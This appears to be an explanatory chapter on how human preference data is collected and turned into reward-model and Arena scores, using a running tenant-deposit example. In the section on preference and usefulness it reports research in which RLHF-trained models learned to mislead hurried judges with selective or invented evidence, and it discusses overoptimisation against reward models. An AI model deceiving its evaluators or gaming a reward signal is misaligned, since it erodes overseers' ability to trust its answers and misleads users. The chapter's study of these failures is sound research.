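# Human preferences and reward models as evaluators of language models

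## Preferences, usefulness and reward models

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, called a prompt, and continues it with an answer. Developers train these models on vast amounts of writing, then train them further to act as assistants that explain, advise, draft letters and write code. To find out how good the answers are, developers often show people two of them and ask which one they prefer. Developers use these choices to rank models and to train reward models, which score answers in people's place. How much these scores reveal about the quality of an answer depends on how closely people's preferences match what benefits them, and people can prefer an answer that benefits them less.

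Some answers need no such judgment. An arithmetic exercise has one solution, and a program can check it. But even a simple question can have several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, uses questions like it to check that a model does not rate "red" far above "green". A request for advice has too many good answers to list, and they differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution all at once. Researchers in translation and summarisation long relied on a program that counted how many words the machine's output shared with a reference text written by a person. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that models trained to raise this score came to produce text that scored well but was not fluent.

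Suppose a tenant writes, "I moved out two months ago and my landlord still has my deposit. What can I do?" Answer A is short, warm and certain. It says that the landlord has no right to the money and that a firm letter today will bring it back. Answer B is longer and less comforting. It first says that deadlines and deductions depend on where the tenant lives and on the tenancy agreement, then asks about both and suggests writing to the landlord for an itemised list of deductions before threatening anything. There is no answer key for marking these answers, but anyone can pick one over the other.

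### From a choice to a score

A preference pair consists of the prompt, the two answers and a record of such a pick. The person picking may be a user of the model or an annotator, someone a company recruits to judge answers. Comparisons are popular because they require so little of people. As Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, people need only indicate which behaviour they prefer, without having to specify what desirable behaviour is.

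But people are slow and expensive, and a developer may want scores for millions of answers. Developers therefore train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training on many preference pairs adjusts the model until the answer people chose tends to get the higher number. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' numbers determines the predicted chance that a person would choose one over the other. If annotators keep picking answers like A, the reward model might give A a 2.1 and B a 1.4. These numbers predict which answer people would choose and are not an independent check on whether either answer is right about deposit law. Some developers skip this training and prompt a general language model to compare or grade the answers; a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

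Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train a language model, called the policy model. The policy model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle repeats, usually with a penalty that grows as the policy model drifts from its starting point. With the scores above, the policy model would gradually give tenants more answers like A.

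### Training signal and evaluator

Developers can also use a reward model outside training, to score the answers of several finished models and see which does best. Gehrmann sees scoring text for training and scoring it for evaluation as essentially the same task. Reward models and evaluation metrics both take in generated text and output a number for its quality, and they share faults such as rewarding a confident tone, greater length, and style over content. Yet researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other's work. Fewer than a tenth of the citations Gehrmann counted crossed from one field to the other.

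The same fault has different effects in evaluation and training. In an evaluation, extra credit for confidence puts A above B and inflates the scores of models that sound confident. This is a real error, but it doesn't change the models under test, and anyone who notices it can correct the scores or rerun the test with another evaluator. In training, each added degree of confidence earns more reward, whether or not the facts support it, so the policy model moves toward the kind of text that the reward model overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. If training continues far enough, it leads to overoptimisation, where the score rises while the answers get worse. If the developer then evaluates the result with the same reward model, the evaluation will show success. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods, but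 opposes letting one kind of model replace the other.

A fault introduced in training is also harder to undo than one introduced later. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, building preferences into the training of a prediction system discards information that no later step can restore. Preferences applied only after the prediction can still be adjusted. Building them into training can nevertheless be better when people find it too laborious to apply their own preferences to raw predictions.

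Other faults matter only in training. Developers mostly test reward models for accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at 0 and the tenant's two answers at 0.900 and 0.901, with the better answer scoring higher. The order is correct, which is all an evaluator needs. But a policy model hardly ever produces gibberish, so in training nearly all its answers get almost the same reward, and the algorithm has little signal to learn from.

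In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training slows as the variance of the reward model's scores falls across the answers the policy model is likely to give. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of that variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. At least in the simplified setting of their proof, training can therefore be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory. Since the variance also depends on the policy model, a reward model that works well for one policy model may work poorly for another. Malik and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy model came from different lineages, and choosing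 the reward model that scored highest on their benchmark did not guarantee a good model after training.

### Where preference and usefulness part

An answer is useful to the extent that it benefits the person who asked. For the tenant, that means getting the deposit back, or learning early that the claim is hopeless, without wasting weeks or starting a needless quarrel. Almost all of this happens after the conversation ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines utility formally in terms of what the person goes on to do and what follows from it, leaving out the text of the answer. A preference is only a measurable proxy for the benefit to the person. It can fail to match that benefit because the judge cannot tell which answer is right, is not the person who needed it, or judges before the consequences occur.

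**RLHF can make wrong answers harder for people to detect.** In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. A correct verdict paid double. The researchers then trained the model against a reward model built on votes from Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors choose between answers from two models. The readers' error rate rose from 40.8% before training to 48.2% after. With a reward model trained on human judgments of this same task, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Readers approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points respectively, but the answers' correctness barely changed. The models had become better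 at defending wrong answers, for example with selective or invented evidence.

Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model was small even for its time, so the figures don't measure how often careful experts make mistakes. They do show that a hurried judge's preference can carry very little information about correctness.

The same problem arises with legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people in the UK a series of legal cases with advice from either a lawyer or a language model. The half who were not told the source were significantly more willing to act on the language model's advice. A second experiment with 78 people gave the same result. Willingness to act on advice does not show that the advice is sound, and laypeople have little basis for judging whether it is. The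 tenant is not an unusual user, either. Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 58% of respondents were willing to ask a language model about tenancy law, compared with 25% for civil disputes.

**Annotators' choices can differ from users' preferences.** An annotator comparing answers A and B has no deposit at stake and may choose B, correctly under the company's guidelines, because it is careful and complete. But a tenant who leaves the country on Friday may need one thing to do today. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators' choices are typically judgments of whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than their preferences as end users. The mismatch can do harm. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their majority view will let such tropes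 through to the people they hurt. The argument is based on how annotation works, and the paper does not measure how far annotators and users differ.

**The judgment comes too early.** Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping assistant on the judgments of a simulated customer, played by a larger language model. For one version, the customer judged as soon as the conversation ended. For the other, it judged after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other, each with a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant out of 5 at the end of the conversation, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

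| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility in this experiment is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest product that meets it. So the first assistant left people, on average, worse off than if they had bought nothing, yet its immediate ratings were level with those of the assistant that helped them. The setting was narrow, with one small model and answers written in advance. Part of the problem was also that the shoppers could not check the products' features themselves.

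An expert with an afternoon to spend could probably have caught most of the errors in the reading test. But they still wouldn't know what the tenant would find acceptable, and they would be judging before the landlord had replied.

### Preferences, values and welfare

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object to making preferences the target even if the judge were a well-informed user who waited for the outcome. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why. People construct preferences from their reasons and values in particular circumstances, so a record of a choice is a poor guide to what they would endorse in a new case. The tenant who picks A may have wanted reassurance, brevity, or a fight, and each would call for a different answer to the next question. A reward model also gives each answer a single number, which assumes that people can always trade one value against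 another. Someone who must choose between a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and a secure country without political freedom may find neither option better and yet not find them equal, which a single score for each option cannot represent.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly warns that the preferences people reveal through their choices may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A preference is adaptive when a person has lowered it to match what they expect to get. For example, a tenant who has lost every previous deposit may be content with advice to give up the current one.

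Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people do weigh their values against one another. For a general assistant, they propose that the target should instead be standards for what a good assistant does, which the people affected would have to agree on. Annotators' choices would then be data about those standards.

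Defenders of preferences can argue that a developer who overrules users in the name of their real interests needs a theory of those interests, which the users may not share. Choosing between two answers at least lets people decide for themselves. People can also make many such choices, on any subject, whereas following every tenant until the money arrives is rarely practical. And the view that satisfying preferences makes people better off still has philosophical support. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends it for informed preferences, which are based on accurate information and considered judgment. But Fumagalli accepts that the standard criticisms cast doubt on the view for people's actual preferences, such as a quick choice between two answers. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejects it even for informed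 and rational preferences.

A position between these seems the most usable for evaluation. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) holds that preferences do not constitute welfare but can be evidence of it. The evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. An annotator who compares answers to a stranger's question is not concerned with their own interests, and a hurried reader or a shopper who has yet to open the box is not a good enough judge. Fumagalli objects that it is hard to establish whether preferences are good evidence of welfare without relying on some theory of what welfare is. This is a serious difficulty for welfare as a whole, but a smaller one for many practical questions, where people can agree beforehand on what would count as success, such as a tenant getting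 a deposit back, and then check whether it happened.

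## How human preferences are collected

To collect preferences between two answers, a developer first chooses the source of the prompts, the models that answer them, the judges, the judges' instructions and the ratings they can give. The developer later discards some of the judgments. Each of these decisions can change which answer is recorded as preferred.

Methods of collecting human preferences vary widely. For the HH-RLHF dataset, the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to act as users (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Visitors to Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, under rules described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India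 chose among four answers (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Chat products often put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer.

| Method | Who judges | What they are asked | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers acting as users | Which of two answers is more helpful and honest? | A real need behind the question; ties |
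| Arena | Anonymous visitors | Which of two answers to your own prompt is better? | Who voted and why; any shared standard |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Which of four answers do you prefer? | A real need behind the set prompts; most of the answers a model would normally give |
| Thumbs buttons | Product users who choose to click | Is this answer good or bad? | A second answer; the views of everyone who didn't click |

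### Prompts and answers

Arena visitors can enter any prompt. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, they found 600 clusters, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. They expected the visitors to be less varied, mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. Anthropic's crowdworkers could also ask for whatever they liked, but they had to make up a need for help. Community Alignment set some prompts in advance so that many people could judge the same answers, and let annotators write the rest.

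Some prompts show the difference between a stronger and a weaker model better than others. Chiang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming a game in Python but only 53% on film recommendations.

The choice of models to compare matters just as much. Both answers in an HH-RLHF pair came from Anthropic's models, sometimes from the same one. The models improved during the project: early answers came from a basic assistant, later ones were usually the best of 16 drafts according to an early reward model, and the last came from RLHF-trained models that Anthropic replaced about once a week. Arena's operators pair different models and favour pairs of similar strength, because those results are the most uncertain. This reduces the number of votes needed but gives visitors the pairs that are hardest to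 judge.

Annotators can't show what they prefer if the answers they choose between are too alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, the dataset will not record the difference. When the researchers drew four answers at a time from each of 21 models, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that leaned towards traditional values such as religion and family. Asking a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The Community Alignment dataset uses this method for three of the four opening answers, and the fourth is the model's ordinary reply. Annotators therefore mostly compare answers a model would not normally give, so their choices probably reveal less about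 its everyday mistakes.

### The question and the buttons

Anthropic told its crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest answer and warned them about invented websites and statistics, but largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more* harmful one, so training a harmless model on those pairs requires reversing them. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. It gives voters no standard for choosing, because Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to hold so many people to one grading scheme.

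In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people favour agreeable answers somewhat in HH-RLHF and Arena but hardly at all in Community Alignment. Differences in how these datasets were collected may explain this. The paper suggests that an Arena voter may be picking a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more explicitly about values.

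A judge who sees no difference between two answers needs some way to record that. Anthropic's interface offered a scale of preference strength, and the researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference. Arena has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves out ties when measuring how accurately a reward model predicts Arena votes. Both exclusions make people look more decisive than they were.

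How often people are undecided also depends on the question. In the HUMAINE study (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*), people talked with two models at once and then compared them on four qualities and overall. They called the overall comparison a tie 10% of the time, but the comparison on trust, ethics and safety a tie 65% of the time. An overall vote may therefore carry very little information about whether a model can be trusted.

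Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings of single responses, not preference pairs. Users have no second response to compare, so they judge the one they got against what they have come to expect. Rating is optional, and people who are delighted or annoyed may be more likely to do it.

People's expectations also rise over time. Arena's "both are bad" button collects the same kind of absolute verdict, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used it to test whether people's standards had changed. The paper analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The stronger model's share of the votes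 that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024, so people had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. The same voters grew harsher over time, so the arrival of more sceptical voters cannot fully explain the increase.

If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings drift the same way, a product that never changes will seem to get worse. Chen and colleagues propose having people judge other unchanged models over the same period and subtracting the shared drift. On the Arena data, this cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

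### Filtering out bad work

Researchers usually check paid annotators by measuring how well their labels agree with the researchers' own and with one another's. Bai and colleagues tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations, but found that those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, so filtering by agreement would have penalized some of the most valuable work. The researchers instead read samples of the crowdworkers' writing, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge well. At that stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so the dataset depends heavily on their habits.

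Community Alignment's annotators completed training and attention tests, and people audited the reasons the annotators gave for their choices. In HUMAINE, a language model monitored conversations live and flagged lazy or repetitive messages. Participants were removed after three warnings, which happened to less than 1.6% of them.

Arena can't train its visitors, so Chiang and colleagues tested a statistical filter that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 normal users and 25 they had identified by hand as anomalous, such as people who typed "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 anomalous users. Since the filter measures only how far someone's votes depart from the usual pattern, it could flag an honest visitor with unusual tastes.

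### Error and disagreement

That visitor's votes would look like noise without being mistakes. Similarly, one judge of the tenant's two answers may choose A for its brevity and another B for its caveats, and both can be right about what they want. But a judge who chooses A because they believe its claim that the landlord has no right to the money may be mistaken.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question. Researchers can calculate it with or without ties, so rates from different studies are not always comparable. With two answers and no ties, two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, which is not far above chance.

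An agreement rate of 63% can arise in different ways. Suppose every pair has a better answer that anyone would recognise with enough care, but each judge picks the wrong one a quarter of the time. Two judges are then both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so they agree about 63% of the time. Now suppose judges never make mistakes, but three-quarters of the pairs divide people evenly. Judges agree on all of the remaining quarter and on half of the rest, which is again about 63%. Adding judges solves the problem if mistakes are the cause, because independent errors tend to cancel out, but if people really disagree, it only measures the split more precisely.

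Researchers need many judgments of the same answers to tell slips from real disagreement. With ten judges, slips at this rate would typically produce 7–3 or 8–2 splits on each pair, while real disagreement would produce some unanimous verdicts and many near-even splits. HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt, so researchers can't run this test on it. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. It also includes written reasons for 44% of the choices, which can show whether a person overlooked something or wanted something else.

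Chiang and colleagues drew 160 random Arena battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had graduate students judge the answers again, checking facts with a search engine. Two of these experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time on the battles with Llama and 79.4% on those with GPT-3.5. They disagreed mostly on prompts without a correct answer, where either choice was defensible. Arena voters agreed with the experts between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to voters' mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

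The shortfall varied with the models being compared, though. On the Llama battles, voters agreed with the experts 12 to 17 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. On the GPT-3.5 battles, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Developers therefore can't attribute a fixed share of disagreement to carelessness.

### Errors that annotators overlook

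Some errors lower people's ratings far more than others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models and some by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error. A different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the rating.

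Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's rating the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Four types of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they were so rare in these texts that we can conclude little about them from the study. Annotators also agreed least about factual errors, with a score of 0.64 compared with 0.94 for refusals, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement.

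A second experiment varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them for comparison. These are the shares of answers with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
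|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found the most there. The researchers' figures are rough, since 300 answers across five writing styles leaves at most about 60 per style, and the checkers knew what the experiment was about. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But none of these problems seems large enough to explain why crowdworkers found only about one error in the authoritative answers for every eleven the researchers found.

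The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven or more kinds of error.

The models in this study were weak by 2026 standards, and it appears that no one has directly repeated the study with current ones. Stronger models should make fewer factual errors on everyday topics, so annotators would have fewer to miss. But the remaining errors may be harder to notice, as they were in Wen and colleagues' reading test after the model was trained. HUMAINE tested much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found many ties on trust. Those ties could mean that people still struggled to judge trustworthiness, that the models were equally trustworthy, or that the conversations never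 tested it.

### Why judging gets harder

The answers that people judge have become longer. The average answer was 79 tokens in HH-RLHF, compared with 269 on Arena by January 2024. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so a judge with three minutes can check a smaller share of them. If the answer is technical, a judge who doesn't know the subject may be unable to check any of its claims.

A small lapse of attention can also reverse a choice between two answers of similar quality. Bai and colleagues noticed that choosing became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated. Their reward models also predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. The lower accuracy doesn't prove that the crowdworkers were struggling, since such pairs were also rarer in the training data and had similar scores by construction.

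Experts who check answers carefully can make a stronger model's lead clearer. In the Arena comparison, the graduate students preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 87% and 89% of battles, compared with 81% for the voters. But the students also had a search engine, instructions to use it, and three to five minutes per comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from their expertise.

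Longer conversations let a judge see how a model handles follow-up questions and whether it remembers what came before. Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns, while HUMAINE required at least three and had a median of six. HUMAINE sends each message to both models, because separate conversations would soon diverge and could not be compared fairly. As a result, a follow-up question that makes sense after one answer may not fit the other. Extra turns don't make a model's factual claims easier to verify.

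Telling people to check facts achieves little if they have no time or reason to do it. Anthropic's detailed instructions told crowdworkers to be suspicious of web links, yet the workers often preferred answers whose links did not work. A program could have caught those links. For mathematics and code, Frick and colleagues avoid human judgment by using problems whose answers a program can verify. Answers to the tenant's question can be checked only in part. A judge who knows where the tenant lives can look up the deadline for returning a deposit, but not whether the landlord will respond better to a firm letter or a polite request.

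## How comparisons become scores

Preference pairs record only choices, such as A over B or C over A. To rank language models or train a reward model, developers need to turn these choices into scores. They usually do so with the Bradley–Terry model. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and people have long used it to rank sports teams.

### The Bradley–Terry model

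Give each answer a positive number, u, for its strength, and suppose that people choose between two answers in proportion to their strengths. An answer twice as strong as its rival then wins two times out of three:

P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

Researchers normally work with the natural logarithm of the strength, r = log u, and this is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by u_A gives

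P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The prediction now depends only on the difference between the two scores. The sigmoid function, written σ, turns this difference into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The tenant's answers scored 2.1 and 1.4, so the formula predicts that 67% of people will choose A.

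Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the same formula from assumptions about annotators. They assume that each answer has a fixed value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution gives a similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat the Bradley–Terry model as one of a family of random utility models. The others replace σ with a different function.

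On this account, the third of people who choose B have biases that outweigh A's lead of 0.7. The formula doesn't distinguish someone who misread answer A from someone who read it carefully and wanted a more cautious answer.

### Training a reward model

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model. For every token it reads, the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. Developers add a scoring head, a small layer that multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce the score. The last token is convenient because its hidden state can draw on the whole prompt and answer.

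Training runs the same network on both answers in a pair and compares their scores. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when the probability is near zero.

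Suppose an annotator chooses the tenant's answer B, while the model still scores A higher. The update changes the network's weights so that B's score rises and A's falls. The sizes of the changes here are only an illustration:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Score of B (chosen) | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Score of A (rejected) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Predicted chance of choosing B | 33.2% | 47.5% |
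| Loss | 1.10 | 0.74 |

The push on the two scores is proportional to how surprising the choice was. Here it is 0.67, one minus the predicted 0.33 chance of choosing B. If the annotator had chosen A, it would have been 0.33 in the other direction. If two-thirds of annotators choose A, the pushes therefore balance when A's score is about 0.7 higher than B's. The final gap in scores reflects how annotators split, even if those who choose A and those who choose B are different kinds of people.

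Each update also changes the scores of answers that nobody has compared. Learning from this pair might raise the scores of other legal answers that ask where the user lives. A reward model has to generalise because most answers appear in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this sparse data with Arena, where 130 models had each taken part in over 26,000 battles on average, enough to estimate a separate score for every model. They prove that a neural network can still learn the right choice probabilities from sparse comparisons, given enough pairs and a true score that varies smoothly with the features of the text.

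The loss depends only on which answer won, not on how strongly it was preferred. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta tried to account for the strength of preference in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score difference, so that a strongly preferred answer had to lead by more. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits shrank as training scaled up. The textbook also describes how OpenAI handled prompts with several ranked answers when training InstructGPT, an early assistant. Nine ranked answers produce 36 pairs, and if these are scattered through the training data, the reward model can overfit to that prompt. OpenAI therefore averaged the loss over all of a prompt's pairs in a single update.

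Developers usually go through the data only once, also to avoid overfitting, although Malik and colleagues found that a second pass can help.

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry loss, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. They propose training an ordinary classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Correct ordering is enough for best-of-N, where a developer draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Razin and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

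### Why raw scores can't be compared across prompts

Add 5 to the score of every answer to the tenant's question. A now has 7.1 and B has 6.4, but the difference is still 0.7 and the predicted chance of choosing A is still 67%. The same is true of any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every probability and the loss stay the same, so the data cannot determine c(x) when both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt. Its value depends on arbitrary details of the network and its training. If the best answer to the tenant scores 2.1 and a recipe for lentil soup scores 3.5, the recipe isn't necessarily the better answer. A rule such as "discard everything below 1" may be strict for some prompts and lenient for others.

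A developer can still compare two policy models on the same prompts, because subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels c(x). However, prompts with widely spread scores count more in the average difference.

Comparing answers to different prompts would remove most of this freedom. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting pairs to a single prompt, and their analysis favours mixing prompts. But it isn't obvious what a person means by preferring a soup recipe to advice about a deposit. They might be judging how well each answer responds to its prompt, or choosing the subject that interests them more.

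### Rating whole language models

The same formula can rate language models if each model, instead of each answer, gets a score. When Arena launched, it used the Elo system from chess, which changes two players' ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Recent games count for more, which suits a chess player who is improving. But most language models don't change after release, and Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's ratings varied considerably with the order of the votes. In December 2023 they switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the whole history of votes. The fit finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, regardless of their order. Arena's *FAQ* still names Bradley–Terry as the rating system.

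Arena reports the results on the chess scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the same model in different units, with about 174 points to each unit of r. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of the votes that aren't ties, rising to 52.2% with a 15-point lead and 64% with a 100-point lead. For a 10-point lead, it would take about 4,600 such votes between the two models for a 95% confidence interval around the observed win rate to exclude 50%.

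Arena says it multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to match the range of chess ratings. This gives the chess scale only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, a lead of 400 would mean winning only 73% of the time. A copy of Arena's older rating code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, uses base 10. LMArena has since replaced that code with a faster package, which also fits a Bradley–Terry model.

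The 1,000-point offset is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every rating doesn't change any prediction. A rating of 1,200 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings from the same fit.

### Ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. As Clayton explains in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, the original software accepted only wins and losses, so Arena entered every vote twice, recording a tie as one win for each side. Arena also counted "both are bad" votes as ties, so two excellent answers and two useless ones had the same effect on the ratings.

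A gap on Arena therefore predicts average points per vote, with half a point for a tie, and understates how often the stronger model wins when people do choose. The difference can be large, because ties are common. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that they made up roughly 30–40% of votes in three Arena datasets. This is what the gaps mean if 35% of votes are ties:

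| Rating gap | Average points per vote | Share of decisive votes won |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.514 | 52.2% |
| 15 | 0.522 | 53.3% |
| 100 | 0.640 | 71.5% |

Counting ties as half-wins pulls two models' ratings together, which assumes that a tie is evidence of equal ability. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption by predicting each vote from the current ratings, then updating the ratings. Ignoring ties in the updates improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though ties still had to be predicted. The improvement was small, with a relative average of 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. They tested a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each vote, so the benefit may differ for Arena, which fits all votes at once.

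One explanation is that ties mostly reflect the prompt. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of 3,000 prompts, and ties were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest ones. Almost any model can answer an easy prompt, such as one asking for the capital of France. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often they tied.

HUMAINE uses the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which gives ties a probability of their own. When language models A and B are compared, the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are proportional to u_A, u_B and ν√(u_A u_B), where u_A and u_B are the models' strengths and ν sets how common ties are. If the two are equally strong and ν is 1, each outcome has a one-third chance. The formula also implies that ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against this, at least for Arena, where the operators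 already favour pairing models of similar strength.

Petrova and colleagues also report the results differently. A model's score is the expected number of points from comparing it once with each of the other 27 models, with half a point for a tie. This is easier to understand than a rating, but it changes whenever a model is added to or removed from the list.

### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, and can even form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

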